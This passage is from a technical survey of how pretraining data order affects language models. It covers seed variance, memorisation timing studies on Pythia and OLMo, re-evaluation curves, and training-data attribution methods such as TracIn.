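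Near step 190,000, during the first attempt at the last stage of training, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the validation loss remained stable. The training loss is measured on the current batches, so it can move because the text has become easier or harder to predict. The validation loss is measured on a fixed set of text that the model doesn't train on. If the model had become unstable, both should have moved. The Marin team had seen similar shifts when it changed the data mix, but this time the mix was the same. The team concluded that the shuffle was probably putting related text into neighbouring batches.

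Marin went back to step 160,000 and repeated the stage with a Feistel shuffle. The shift did not return, and all the validation losses were lower. The average score on 19 benchmarks rose from 63.0 for the first attempt to 65.2 for the second.

The shuffle can't take all the credit, because Marin also replaced the mathematics data, some of which contained test questions, and later added Python code. The individual scores suggest that the new data mattered a great deal:

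| Benchmark | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3 | 42.7 | +13.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.7 | 69.1 | +14.4 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 10.4 | 15.3 | +5.0 |
| Average of the other 16 | 68.9 | 69.5 | +0.6 |

About three quarters of the total gain came in programming and mathematics, the subjects whose data Marin changed. To separate the effect of the new data from that of the new shuffle, Marin would have had to train a model with only one of the two changes. Each such run would have used about 1.07 trillion tokens.

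Recording the order did not cause the fault. A Feistel shuffle is just as easy to recompute as an affine one, and a stored list of a well-shuffled order would also have worked.

### How much results vary between seeds

Marin's first shuffle was unusually regular. Most developers use a good shuffle, and the order they record is one of a vast number they could have used. EleutherAI's PolyPythias suite gives some idea of how much the outcome depends on that choice. It adds nine runs for each of five small Pythia models, making ten per size with the originals. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that training was mostly stable. Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy and went through similar learning phases at about the same steps.

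Only 2 of the 50 runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters. Their loss jumped during training, and their accuracy fell well below that of the other eight runs of that size. Statistics computed from their parameters began to look unusual long before their accuracy dropped. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps to predict its final accuracy reliably.

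Similar accuracy did not mean similar answers. The study measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa between seeds was about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5. If each question has four options and the models choose them equally often, p_e is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means the models give the same answer on 62.5% of questions. A researcher who traces one answer to the training data may therefore be studying an answer that another seed would not have produced.

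These ten runs cannot show how much of the variation comes from data order, because each seed changed both the order and the initialisation (the random parameter values at the start). Each seed also produced different sequences, because the software shuffled documents before packing them. The two outliers could likewise have come from the order, the initialisation, or a combination of the two.

### The runs meant to separate order from initialisation

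The PolyPythias release also includes six models with 160 million parameters, three labelled as varying only the data order and three as varying only the initialisation. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used them to study which kinds of text moved a model most towards its final parameters at each stage of training. The pattern hardly changed across the initialisation runs and changed somewhat more across the data-order runs, so the paper suggested that data order may matter more.

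Two months later, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) audited the runs and found that the three labelled as having different initialisations have the same initialisation and data order as the original Pythia model. Their parameters differ from the original's at step 0 but match them exactly at step 1. The earlier comparison was between new data orders and near-copies of a single run, so it can't show how much initialisation matters.

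By the end of training, the three near-copies' parameters were still about as far from the original's as those of the models trained in a different data order. The first training step had a learning rate of zero, so it did not change the parameters, but the Adam optimizer stored the gradient in its running averages. Tang and colleagues think that a reset then restored the original parameters but left those averages in place. They tested this explanation by predicting the next update for one small part of the model, and the prediction matched the real update almost perfectly (cosine similarity 0.997).

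A single leftover gradient therefore moved the final parameters about as far as a new shuffle did. So a small mistake in a logger, such as one stray random draw, could matter to someone who needs an exact replay, though it wouldn't necessarily make the resulting model worse.

Tang and colleagues also retrained the original model with the same initialisation, data order and code version, but on 8 GPUs instead of 32. To compare two models, they gave one a strong preference for an animal, had it write lists of numbers, and trained the other on the lists. The second model often acquires the preference in such experiments, especially if it started as a copy of the first. Among the runs with clear transfer, the animal's probability typically rose by 35.3 percentage points when both started as copies of the same model, but by only 6.0 when they had the same initialisation and different data orders.

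Transfer between the retrained model and the original was about as weak as between models trained with different data orders. On this measure, changing the number of GPUs, and therefore how the sums were grouped, seems to have mattered about as much as reshuffling the data. This result from a language model supports what Summers and Dinneen had found mainly in image classifiers, though only one model was retrained.

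### Order and initialisation in other experiments

Other studies have separated the effects of data order and initialisation, and they generally find that the two are similar in size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times in each of three setups. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0072 when only the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the initialisation changed, and 0.0082 when both changed.

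If the two factors acted independently, their variances would add, and changing both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The measured value is lower, which fits the paper's claim that any small disturbance can produce most of the variation. But with only five runs in each group, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a third, so these figures can't show which factor matters more.

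Models with similar loss can also behave differently. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that neither factor affected accuracy on examples like those in training, but both affected accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of examples about equally. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the scores of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied widely between seeds on several benchmarks, even when the data order stayed the same. This result is less reassuring than the one from PolyPythias, and it means that fixing the data order alone doesn't make two runs comparable.

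Data order may also have no fixed effect of its own. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on made-up geometry problems about cities, changing only the seed. The models' final losses were within 5% of one another, but after further training on a new task, their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%.

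To test whether some data orders were better regardless of initialisation, Yang and Park took ten seeds and trained a model with every pairing of their initialisations and data orders. The data order from the seed with the best original score averaged only 18% with other initialisations, and that seed's initialisation averaged 15% with other data orders. Across all ten seeds, the correlation between a seed's original score and its data order's average score with other initialisations was 0.02. A developer could not have used these results to choose a data order and expected it to work well with a new initialisation.

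Yang and Park interpret the results as an interaction, in which an order helps only with the right initialisation. But they trained only one model for each pairing, so some of the scatter could come from small numerical differences between runs. Training several models with the same pairing would show how much of it does.

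## Relating when data was seen to what the model retains and can do

A developer might want to know whether the point at which a model is trained on a text affects what it retains. If models retain recent text best, private material would be safer early in training, and the most useful material would help more late in training. A researcher can study this on a finished run with a data-order record and a set of checkpoints.

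### Scoring text before and after the model reads it

The researcher picks sequences from known training steps, adds held-out text the model never trained on, and scores every sequence at every checkpoint. A common score is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole sequence. The scores show how well the model predicted each training sequence before it trained on it, just afterwards, and much later.

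The held-out text is necessary because a model in training gets better at predicting almost everything. If its score on a sequence rises after it trains on that sequence, some of the rise is general improvement. Its score on held-out text rises only because of general improvement, so that rise is the amount to subtract.

Other problems are harder to remove. A sequence may have copies elsewhere in the corpus, so the model may have trained on it more often than a single position in the record indicates. The data mixture may change during the run, so early and late batches contain different kinds of text. The learning rate usually changes too. If a model retains text from step 100,000 better than text from step 10,000, the cause could be the size of the updates at those steps rather than how recently the model trained on the text.

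### Pythia's test of timing

The Pythia team expected models to memorise more of the text they saw late in training. Several members thought of a transformer, the type of network most language models use, as adding new information to an internal store and then reprocessing the whole store. On this view, a model has had less time to reprocess text it saw recently, so it is more likely to repeat that text word for word.

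To test this, Biderman and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and had it continue with the most likely token at each step. They classed the first 64 tokens of a sequence as a memorised passage if the model reproduced the second 32 exactly. They then counted the memorised passages in each group of 512 consecutive sequences.

If timing makes no difference, a memorised passage is equally likely to turn up anywhere in the data order, and the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event occurs when its rate is constant. The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fitted this distribution very well, with and without near-duplicates in the corpus. Biderman and colleagues concluded that developers can't protect sensitive text by moving it to the beginning or end of training. They still suggested putting it at the beginning,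 so that a developer could notice the memorisation before the run ended.

The Poisson result is good evidence against a large change in the rate of memorisation, but the test could easily miss a modest, gradual one. It compared the sizes of the counts with those a Poisson distribution predicts, and ignored their order. Suppose the average count rose steadily from 3.6 per group at the start of training to 4.4 at the end. The variance of the counts would be about 4.05, compared with 4 for a constant rate, a difference too small to see on a plot. Comparing the average counts in the two halves of training would reveal the rise. They would be 3.8 and 4.2, and with 143,000 groups in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap larger than 0.02.

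### Term counts and accuracy

In the same paper, Biderman and colleagues used the record to study the model's abilities. For each checkpoint, they counted how often certain terms had appeared in the training data so far, then compared the counts with the model's accuracy on questions about those terms.

The arithmetic questions asked for the sum or product of two numbers, the first from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50. For each first number, the team averaged accuracy over all the second numbers and compared it with how often the first number appeared in training. For TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, they counted how often the main people, places and things in each question and its answer appeared in training.

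After step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on terms they had seen more often. Smaller models mostly never did. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common and least common tenths of the numbers widened as training went on.

The pattern may have appeared suddenly in larger models more because they had become able to do the task than because of the data. Models with under 1 billion parameters rarely answered correctly even with 16 worked examples in the prompt, and a model that gets nearly every question wrong can't do much better on common terms than on rare ones.

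Counting terms up to each checkpoint also adds less information than it seems to, because the data are shuffled. A term that appears a million times by the end of training will have appeared about 455,000 times by step 65,000, and one that appears 10,000 times will have appeared about 4,550 times, so the ranking of terms hardly changes between checkpoints. The study therefore can't separate the effect of exposure so far from other ways in which common terms differ from rare ones. For example, 10 is a common number, but it is also easy to multiply by. Rare names would make a better test, since chance can put most appearances of one name early in training and most of another's late.

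The term counts for the 2.8-billion-parameter model may also come from the wrong corpus, because the team used the "deduplicated" models but this one may have been trained on the standard Pile.

### Forgetting and relearning

Pythia's Poisson test measured each passage once, so it could not show whether a model memorises a passage, forgets it and recovers it. Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, removed repeated passages from their sample, then tested 1.2 million passages at 112 evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMo 7B, using the Pythia team's 32-token rule.

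At one checkpoint or another, the model could reproduce 44,559 of the passages, or 3.7%. The final model could reproduce 26,423, or 2.2%. Half of those had first appeared within the first 6% of training, but most did not stay memorised throughout. At the checkpoint three quarters of the way through, for example, the model could reproduce 4,722 passages that it had failed on at the checkpoint before, and it had reproduced all but 129 of them at some earlier point. By the next checkpoint it could no longer reproduce 4,538 passages, but it later reproduced all except 102 of these again.

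Leybzon and Kervadec also found that, as the total grew, the number of passages gained per checkpoint stayed nearly constant, while the number lost started low and rose. Passages from the first checkpoints were the most stable. Leybzon and Kervadec therefore tentatively advised developers to put sensitive text in the middle of training, but noted that only a controlled experiment could confirm this.

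Their main experiment has a serious gap because they could not find the order in which OLMo had read its data. They knew when the model could reproduce a passage, but not when it had trained on it. At the first checkpoint after training began, the model had completed about 1% of the run. If the sampled passages were spread evenly, it had read about 12,000 of them, yet it could already reproduce 3,096. That would mean it had memorised a quarter of the sampled passages it had read, while the final model could reproduce only 2.2%. More likely, many of these passages are stock phrases, such as licence terms or website notices, which the model had met in other documents. Removing repeats from a small sample does not remove copies from the rest of the corpus. The "early" passages may therefore be stable because the model keeps reading the same text.

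In Leybzon and Kervadec's chart of passages that the final model could reproduce, the total jumps by 4,177 at the last checkpoint. The jump comes from how they chose the passages, because any checkpoint will look exceptional if researchers select the text it happens to get right. When they instead chose passages that the three-quarter checkpoint could reproduce, the jump moved to that checkpoint.

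They repeated the work with Pythia 6.9B, sampling from known points in the data order, and found similar but weaker trends. They hoped this would rule out the learning rate as an explanation, because they believed Pythia's was constant. But *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* describes Pythia's learning rate as rising and then falling along a cosine curve, so the repeat can't rule out that explanation.

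### Text that seems to come back

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) looked for passages that returned after a model seemed to have forgotten them, even though it had not read them again. They tested Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, an LLM360 model, on sequences that the models had read once, early in training. They kept only text that a standard compression program could not shrink by more than about a fifth, which excluded number patterns and other simple repetition. They also repeated the analysis after removing any sequence that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with another.

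Duan and colleagues measured edit distance instead of exact matches. Edit distance is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's 64-token continuation into the original. It rose and fell between checkpoints with no overall trend. For some sequences, it fell from above 50 to below 10 within 10,000 steps. The researchers call such sequences latent memories, meaning that the model still holds them although its output at a given checkpoint doesn't show it.

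To test this idea, they added a little random noise to every parameter, 200 times, and kept the continuation closest to the original. This recovered many of the latent sequences. It did not recover sequences the model had never reproduced, or sequences it had not yet read. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model did not recover the latent sequences.

A small change in the model can produce a large change in edit distance, which may explain part of the effect. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 0.45 and the second most likely token has 0.44. If later training swaps these values, the model outputs the wrong token, and the rest of the sequence may differ too. The edit distance could rise from 0 to 50 even though the model has barely changed, and a little noise could reverse the choice again. The latent sequences also had a much lower loss than the others, which is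 consistent with this explanation because it means the model was already close to producing them.

The claim that one exposure was enough is less secure. The paper's examples include a standard disclaimer from a blog and an automatic reply from a chat program. Text like this probably exists in many slightly different versions, and versions that differ every 20 or so tokens would pass the duplicate filter. A stricter control would be to count sequences that the model hadn't seen but that also go from a distance above 50 to one below 10. If these are as common as they are among seen sequences, the model is completing a familiar template and didn't need to have seen that particular copy.

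### Estimating the effect of reading a batch

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* measures how much better a model predicts a text because it trained on it. Nobody can observe the same run without the text, so the study estimates the missing result from held-out text. The method, which comes from econometrics, is called difference-in-differences:

M(g, c) = [Y_c(g) − Y_{g−1}(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_{g−1}(∞)]

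Here g is the step at which the model trained on the text, c is a later checkpoint, and Y is the average log-likelihood. The symbol ∞ marks text the model never trained on. The first bracket is the improvement on the trained text from just before step g to checkpoint c, and the second is the improvement on held-out text over the same period.

The following example uses invented scores. Log-likelihoods are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

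| Text | Before step g | At checkpoint c | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read at step g | −5,000 | −4,880 | +120 |
| Held out | −5,010 | −4,950 | +60 |

The model improved by 120 on the text it had read and by 60 on text it had not read, so training on the text accounts for an improvement of 120 − 60 = 60. A researcher who compared only the scores at checkpoint c would get 70, because the text from step g was slightly easier from the start.

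The study used 2,000 held-out sequences for comparison, which the model never trained on during the run. Text from a later batch could also serve this purpose until the model reached it. Up to that point, the model improves on that text, as it does on the held-out sequences, only because it gets better at language in general.

The method also reduces noise by comparing each group of texts with its own earlier score. If scores at the two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the estimate is a fifth of what it would be from comparing final scores alone.

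The estimate assumes that the model would have improved as much on the text from step g as on the held-out text if it had not trained on the former, and that the text had no effect on the model before step g. Random shuffling makes both assumptions reasonable, but duplicates can break them. If a copy appeared before step g, the model had already learned some of the text, so the estimate will be too low. If a copy appeared between g and c, the estimate will be too high. To limit this, the study used the models trained on the deduplicated Pile. A changing data mixture can also break the first assumption. For example, when Marin added Python code late in a run, its model would probably have improved faster on code than on general held-out text.

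Applied to Pythia, the method gave three results about timing:

- **Just after exposure**, the effect was larger early in training and rose and fell with the learning rate.
- **Over the following steps**, the effect faded and then levelled off after about 25,000 steps. It was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the 70-million-parameter model had no lasting effect.
- **At step 95,000**, near the end of the first pass through the data, the most recent text had the strongest effect. For many earlier batches, the study could no longer detect one.

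The paper suggests that the learning rate explains all three. The higher the learning rate, the more each batch changes the model, but the more later batches overwrite what came before. The paper therefore advises developers to put text early in training if they don't want the model to memorise it, whereas Leybzon and Kervadec recommend the middle.

Because Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the study treated all the batches between two checkpoints as if the model had trained on them at the same time. On average, "just after exposure" therefore means about 500 steps later, so the immediate effect is probably larger than the one the study measured. The estimates apply to averages over many sequences, so they can't show whether the model memorized a particular one.

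### Scoring past batches with the final model

With only the final model and the data order, a researcher can still score every past batch. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, call the result a training re-evaluation curve:

R(t) = L(Bₜ; θ_T)

The curve plots L(Bₜ; θ_T), the loss of the final parameters θ_T on the batch Bₜ from step t, against t. If the model retained all batches equally well, the curve would be flat, but only if every batch came from the same data mixture. If the developer switched from news to computer code, the curve could drop because code is easier to predict.

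The lowest point of the curve is often well before the end. In one set of runs, the learning rate dropped sharply after 70% of training. The loss on new text kept falling, but the final model did worse on batches from after the drop than on batches from just before it.

The explanation involves AdamW, the version of Adam that developers most often use for language models. At every step, AdamW shrinks the existing parameters slightly, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is a setting called weight decay. Each update therefore fades as training continues. It takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to fade substantially, and dividing this by the total number of steps gives the timescale as a share of the run:

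τ = B / (ηλD)

B is the number of tokens in a batch and D is the number of tokens in the whole run. If ηλ is 0.0001 and the run has 100,000 steps, the timescale is 10,000 steps, so τ is 0.1. About 37% of an update remains after 10,000 further steps, and about 14% remains after 20,000.

When the learning rate falls during training, the last updates fade least but are also the smallest. For example, if ηλ is 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 over four steps (far higher than in practice), the second update starts with a weight of 0.4, and the two steps after it reduce this to 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The final weights of the first, third and fourth updates, calculated the same way, are 0.173, 0.18 and 0.1. The second update therefore contributes most to the final parameters.

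Bergsma and colleagues tested this with models of 610 million parameters. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or batch size had nearly the same effect on the curve when it changed τ by the same amount. A larger τ moved the lowest point earlier. The weights alone overestimated how well models retain early batches, probably because an early update was computed for parameters that have since changed a great deal. After correcting for this, the team could predict the shape of the curve before training, with a correlation of about 0.98 for models up to 3.3 billion parameters.

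### Where to put the most useful data

Bergsma and colleagues used the re-evaluation curve to decide when in training to use the best data. They trained 610-million-parameter models on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a mixture rich in computer code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich text in a different tenth of the run, and measured the loss on new text from the same mixture. With all three schedules, the loss was lowest when the code-rich text was placed where the curve was lowest. This placement was also better than spreading the code-rich text evenly over the run.

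The team measured performance on new text, so these experiments concern what the model can do as well as what it has memorised. The curve came from a uniform mixture of both kinds of text, so the results also suggest that the curve remains useful when the mixture changes.

The team also tested a larger model, with 3.9 billion parameters, that had already trained on 900 billion tokens. They trained it on 18 billion more, including 1.3 billion tokens with extra mathematics. Placing the mathematics halfway through worked slightly better than placing it at the end, at all three learning rates they tested. At the highest learning rate, even the better placement left the model worse than before the additional training.

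The same reasoning may explain a result from Meta's Llama 3. Finishing training on mathematics problems helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. According to Bergsma and colleagues, the larger model's final stage lasted only 40 million tokens, with batches of 16 million, so the model had about three updates at a learning rate close to zero and could hardly learn from the problems.

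### Traces of training order inside the model

The model itself also contains some information about when it saw data. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) further trained Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets, one after another. Each dataset contained questions and answers about different historical figures, with made-up names in place of the real ones so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. The researchers then asked the model about each name and recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text.

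The average activations for the six datasets lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. A simple classifier could tell names in the first dataset from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, including names the classifier had not been trained on. Accuracy was only 52%, barely above chance, for telling the first dataset from the second. After some extra training, the model's own answers about whether a name came from an earlier or later stage were about 80% accurate.

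A dataset's position on this line depends on how much the model trained on it as well as when. When the researchers trained the model on one of the datasets again, that dataset's average moved to the most recent end. Training on a dataset for 15 passes instead of 5 moved its average in the same direction. Even after 30 further passes over all six datasets mixed together, the classifier could still separate the first from the last with about 63% accuracy.

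This signal can't replace a data-order record. The classifier was much worse at identifying when the model had read a particular question, with about 60% accuracy, and even that signal disappeared after mixed training. The experiments also used separate blocks of similar data, unlike a shuffled pre-training run, and the classifier did no better than chance when the six datasets were mixed from the start. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and none was trained from scratch, so nobody yet knows whether a similar signal shows the order of pre-training data.

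### Why the results differ

In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues accept that later work confirmed the hypothesis that Pythia's first test had seemed to reject. But the later studies did not repeat that test with better statistics. They used different definitions of memory:

| Study | Measure of memory | Comparison with unread text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues (Pythia) | Exact match of 32 tokens | None | No visible effect of position |
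| Leybzon and Kervadec | Exact match of 32 tokens | None | Text memorised early is most stable |
| Duan and colleagues | Edit distance over 64 tokens | Only in the noise test | No trend after exposure |
| *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* | Log-likelihood of whole sequences | Held-out text | The effect fades, and recent text has the strongest |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Loss on whole batches | None, but all batches share one mixture | The best-retained point depends on the training settings |

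An exact-match test can miss a change that log-likelihood detects easily. Suppose training raises the probability of each of 32 tokens from 0.30 to 0.33. The whole passage becomes about 21 times as likely, but the model still fails the test if another token has a probability of 0.40 at any point. Recently seen text can therefore have a higher average probability while the number of exact matches stays nearly constant. The test also does not account for how predictable the text was, so a model may complete a standard legal notice correctly without having read that copy.

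The number of exposures probably matters more for exact matches than for average probability. The position paper cites controlled experiments in which models needed repeated exposure to memorise text word for word, and notes that apparent memories of a single exposure are often reconstructions of templates. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that, for both duplicated and rare sequences in the Pythia models, the updates that help the model memorise a sequence point in similar directions. But for duplicated sequences, the rest of training counteracts these updates and causes forgetting, which would explain why the model needs to see them so often.

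To isolate the effect of repetition, *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) divides excerpts from old books into 12 groups of 2,810 and shows each group to the model a fixed number of times, from 1 to 128. The researchers first removed duplicates and any excerpts that a model trained only on the main corpus already seemed to know. The groups are equally hard to predict at the start, so any later difference between them should come from repetition.

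The learning rate could explain why the findings about recent text differ. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* found the strongest effect for the latest batches at step 95,000, when Pythia still had a third of its run ahead and its learning rate had not reached its minimum. Bergsma and colleagues studied completed runs, in which the last updates were often tiny. Models may therefore remember recent text best while the learning rate is still substantial, and somewhat older text best once it has fallen close to zero. If so, a developer would need to know the learning rate schedule to choose a safe point in training for sensitive text.

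Model size also matters, partly because models in the same suite train on the same amount of text, so the larger ones have fewer training tokens per parameter. Bergsma and colleagues found that the dip in the re-evaluation curve became shallower as tokens per parameter increased. Pythia's largest model trained on about 25 tokens per parameter and its smallest on about 4,300, which fits the finding that the smallest had no lasting memory of individual batches. Memory was otherwise fairly predictable across sizes, and the 410-million-parameter model showed a pattern closely resembling that of the 12-billion-parameter model.

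Two existing suites could help separate timing from the other causes. SwaFlow's learning rate stays constant after its warm-up, so a difference between early and late text in those runs can't come from a falling learning rate. The ten PolyPythias runs of each size used the same corpus in different orders, so a researcher could compare a model that trained on a document early with one that trained on it late. Using the same document would remove differences in how hard documents are to predict. The researcher would have to search for each document, because the runs packed it into different sequences. The largest of these models also has only 410 million parameters.

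## Estimating which training examples contributed to a behaviour

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly and its developer wants to know which training text is responsible. The data-order record can narrow the search to what the model read before the error appeared, but a Pythia model reads about a million sequences between one regular checkpoint and the next. Training data attribution gives each sequence a score that estimates how much it contributed to the answer.

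### This run or the average run

A training example's contribution depends on when it appears in training. The toy model's parameter starts at 4 and ends at 6 if batch A comes first, or at 3.5 if batch B does. Without A it would end at 7, so A lowered the result by 1 in the first order and by 3.5 in the second. Averaging the two gives a reduction of 2.25, which is wrong for both runs.

Biderman and colleagues separate these two questions in their position paper. Developers choosing data for the next model need the average, which doesn't depend on any one order. To explain an error in a finished model, they need the run-specific answer, and therefore the data-order record.

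Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why ignoring the order limits any prediction about a particular model. If f is the model's output after training on some dataset and f̂ is a prediction of it, the expected squared error has two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

E is the average over random orders and initialisations. A better method can shrink the first part, but the second comes from the randomness of training. In the toy model, the two possible results are 6 and 3.5, so the best prediction that ignores order is 4.75, which is always wrong by 1.25. Fixing the order and the initialisation removes this error. Averaging run-specific answers over many runs also gives the average answer, but nobody can work out the answer for a particular run from the average alone.

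### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which adds up how much the loss on a test example fell each time the model trained on a given example. Let θₜ be the parameters just before step t, z the training example and z′ the test example. For a small step, the change in the test loss is approximately

ℓ(z′; θₜ₊₁) − ℓ(z′; θₜ) ≈ ∇ℓ(z′; θₜ) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

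This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope over the length of the step. In plain gradient descent with b examples per batch, the parameters move by −ηₜ/b times the sum of the examples' gradients. Each example z in the batch therefore lowers the test loss by about

(ηₜ/b) ∇ℓ(z; θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z′; θₜ)

The dot product is positive when training on z moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the loss on z′. TracIn adds these amounts over every step whose batch contained z, so it needs the data-order record and the parameters at each of those steps.

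Few developers save the parameters that often, so the practical version of TracIn uses k checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(z; θᵢ) · ∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the i-th checkpoint and ηᵢ the learning rate near it. The formula leaves out the division by b, which is the same for every example. With two parameters and two checkpoints, the calculation might look like this:

| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Training gradient | Test gradient | Dot product | Score |
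|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | (2, 1) | (3, −1) | 5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | (1, −2) | (1, 1) | −1 | −0.05 |

The total is +0.45, so the example appears to have helped, but the formula counts the example at both checkpoints regardless of when the model read it. If the data-order record shows that the model read it only near checkpoint 2, the better estimate for this run is −0.05, meaning the example did slight harm.

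The checkpoint formula ignores the order of the training examples, which Pruthi and colleagues consider in one sense an improvement, since another run would use a different order. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, also notes that the checkpoint formula gives two identical examples the same score, while the step-by-step version almost certainly doesn't. The checkpoint version is therefore closer to average attribution, although all its checkpoints come from one run.

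The first-order estimate had a correlation of 0.978 with the real change in loss on a digit classifier small enough to follow at every step. In another test, Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the images in a collection and ranked the images by their effect on their own loss. The top fifth contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with under half for two earlier methods. The ranking is useful for cleaning data, but this test doesn't show whether the scores identify the training examples that caused a prediction about a different example.

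### Gaps between checkpoints

The checkpoint formula uses gradients from a saved model instead of gradients from the step when the model was trained on the text. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* tested a similar substitution, for a different score, by rerunning three stretches of training for Pythia's 70-million-parameter model and saving every step. The correlation between the approximate and exact scores was 0.62 for steps 1,000 to 2,000, 0.81 for steps 10,000 to 11,000, and 0.95 for steps 100,000 to 101,000. The approximation improves later in training because the parameters change less between checkpoints.

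Saving every example's gradient during training would make the approximation unnecessary. Researchers tried this with three-layer language models, storing the change each example made to each parameter outside the word tables. This took 882 GB for a network with roughly 750,000 such parameters. They then looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that changed a given neuron most.

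For one neuron, those words included "war". When the researchers switched the neuron off, the model's prediction changed in 56% of the cases where it predicted "war" either before or after the change. The neuron's activations alone had not revealed this link. But predictions of "brigade", which the method had not picked out, changed just as often. Of the 46 neurons with attributed text, 23 showed at least some connection to particular words, nearly all of them in the last layer. The gradients came from the real training steps, but the analysis pooled examples from the whole run and ignored their order.

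This takes too much storage to be feasible for large models. For Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model, storing one 4-byte number per parameter for each of 146,432,000 sequences would take about 7 exabytes, roughly 270,000 times the size of its 154 full training states combined.

### Adam and later training

TracIn's usual formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train most language models with Adam or AdamW. These optimizers divide each entry of the update by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. Suppose the typical sizes at checkpoint 1 in the example are 4 and 0.5. Dividing by them changes the training gradient from (2, 1) to (0.5, 2) and its dot product with (3, −1) from 5 to −0.5, so the training example now appears harmful instead of helpful.

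Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They removed single examples from the training steps that used them, retrained, and recorded the change in the final test loss. They compared these changes with two estimates, one that assumed plain gradient descent and one that followed AdamW. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

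| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image classifier | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, further pre-training | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pre-training | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

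Following the optimizer actually used in training nearly doubled the correlation for the two language models. The estimates remained poor at high learning rates, where a linear approximation does not describe each step well.

Both estimates in the table include something that TracIn leaves out, which is what later training does to an example's effect. In the toy model, batch A first moves the parameter from 4 to 2, a change of −2. Batch B then halves A's effect, so only −1 of it remains at the end. For plain gradient descent, the part of an example's push at step s that survives to the end of training is approximately

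(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) × (−η_s g/b)

Here g is the example's gradient, I is the identity matrix, and each bracket stands for one later step, with H the matrix of second derivatives for that step's batch. The calculation therefore needs every later batch, in order. In the toy model, H is 1 and η is 0.5, so the one later step halves the effect. Deng and colleagues get the batches and learning rates by replaying the training log. They also found that errors build up with the number of remaining steps, so estimates are most reliable for text seen near the end of a run.

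Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, observed an effect fading in this way by running the counterfactual directly. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, one for each combination of eight seeds and four versions of a single row in one batch. Within each seed, the rest of the data was identical, and the parameters matched bit for bit until the altered batch at step 200 of 9,536. Two of the versions contained different 194-token passages of ordinary prose. Fifty steps later, models trained on one of these passages had a lower loss on it than models trained on the other, by 0.039 for one passage and 0.044 for the other. The loss was lower in all eight seeds for both passages.

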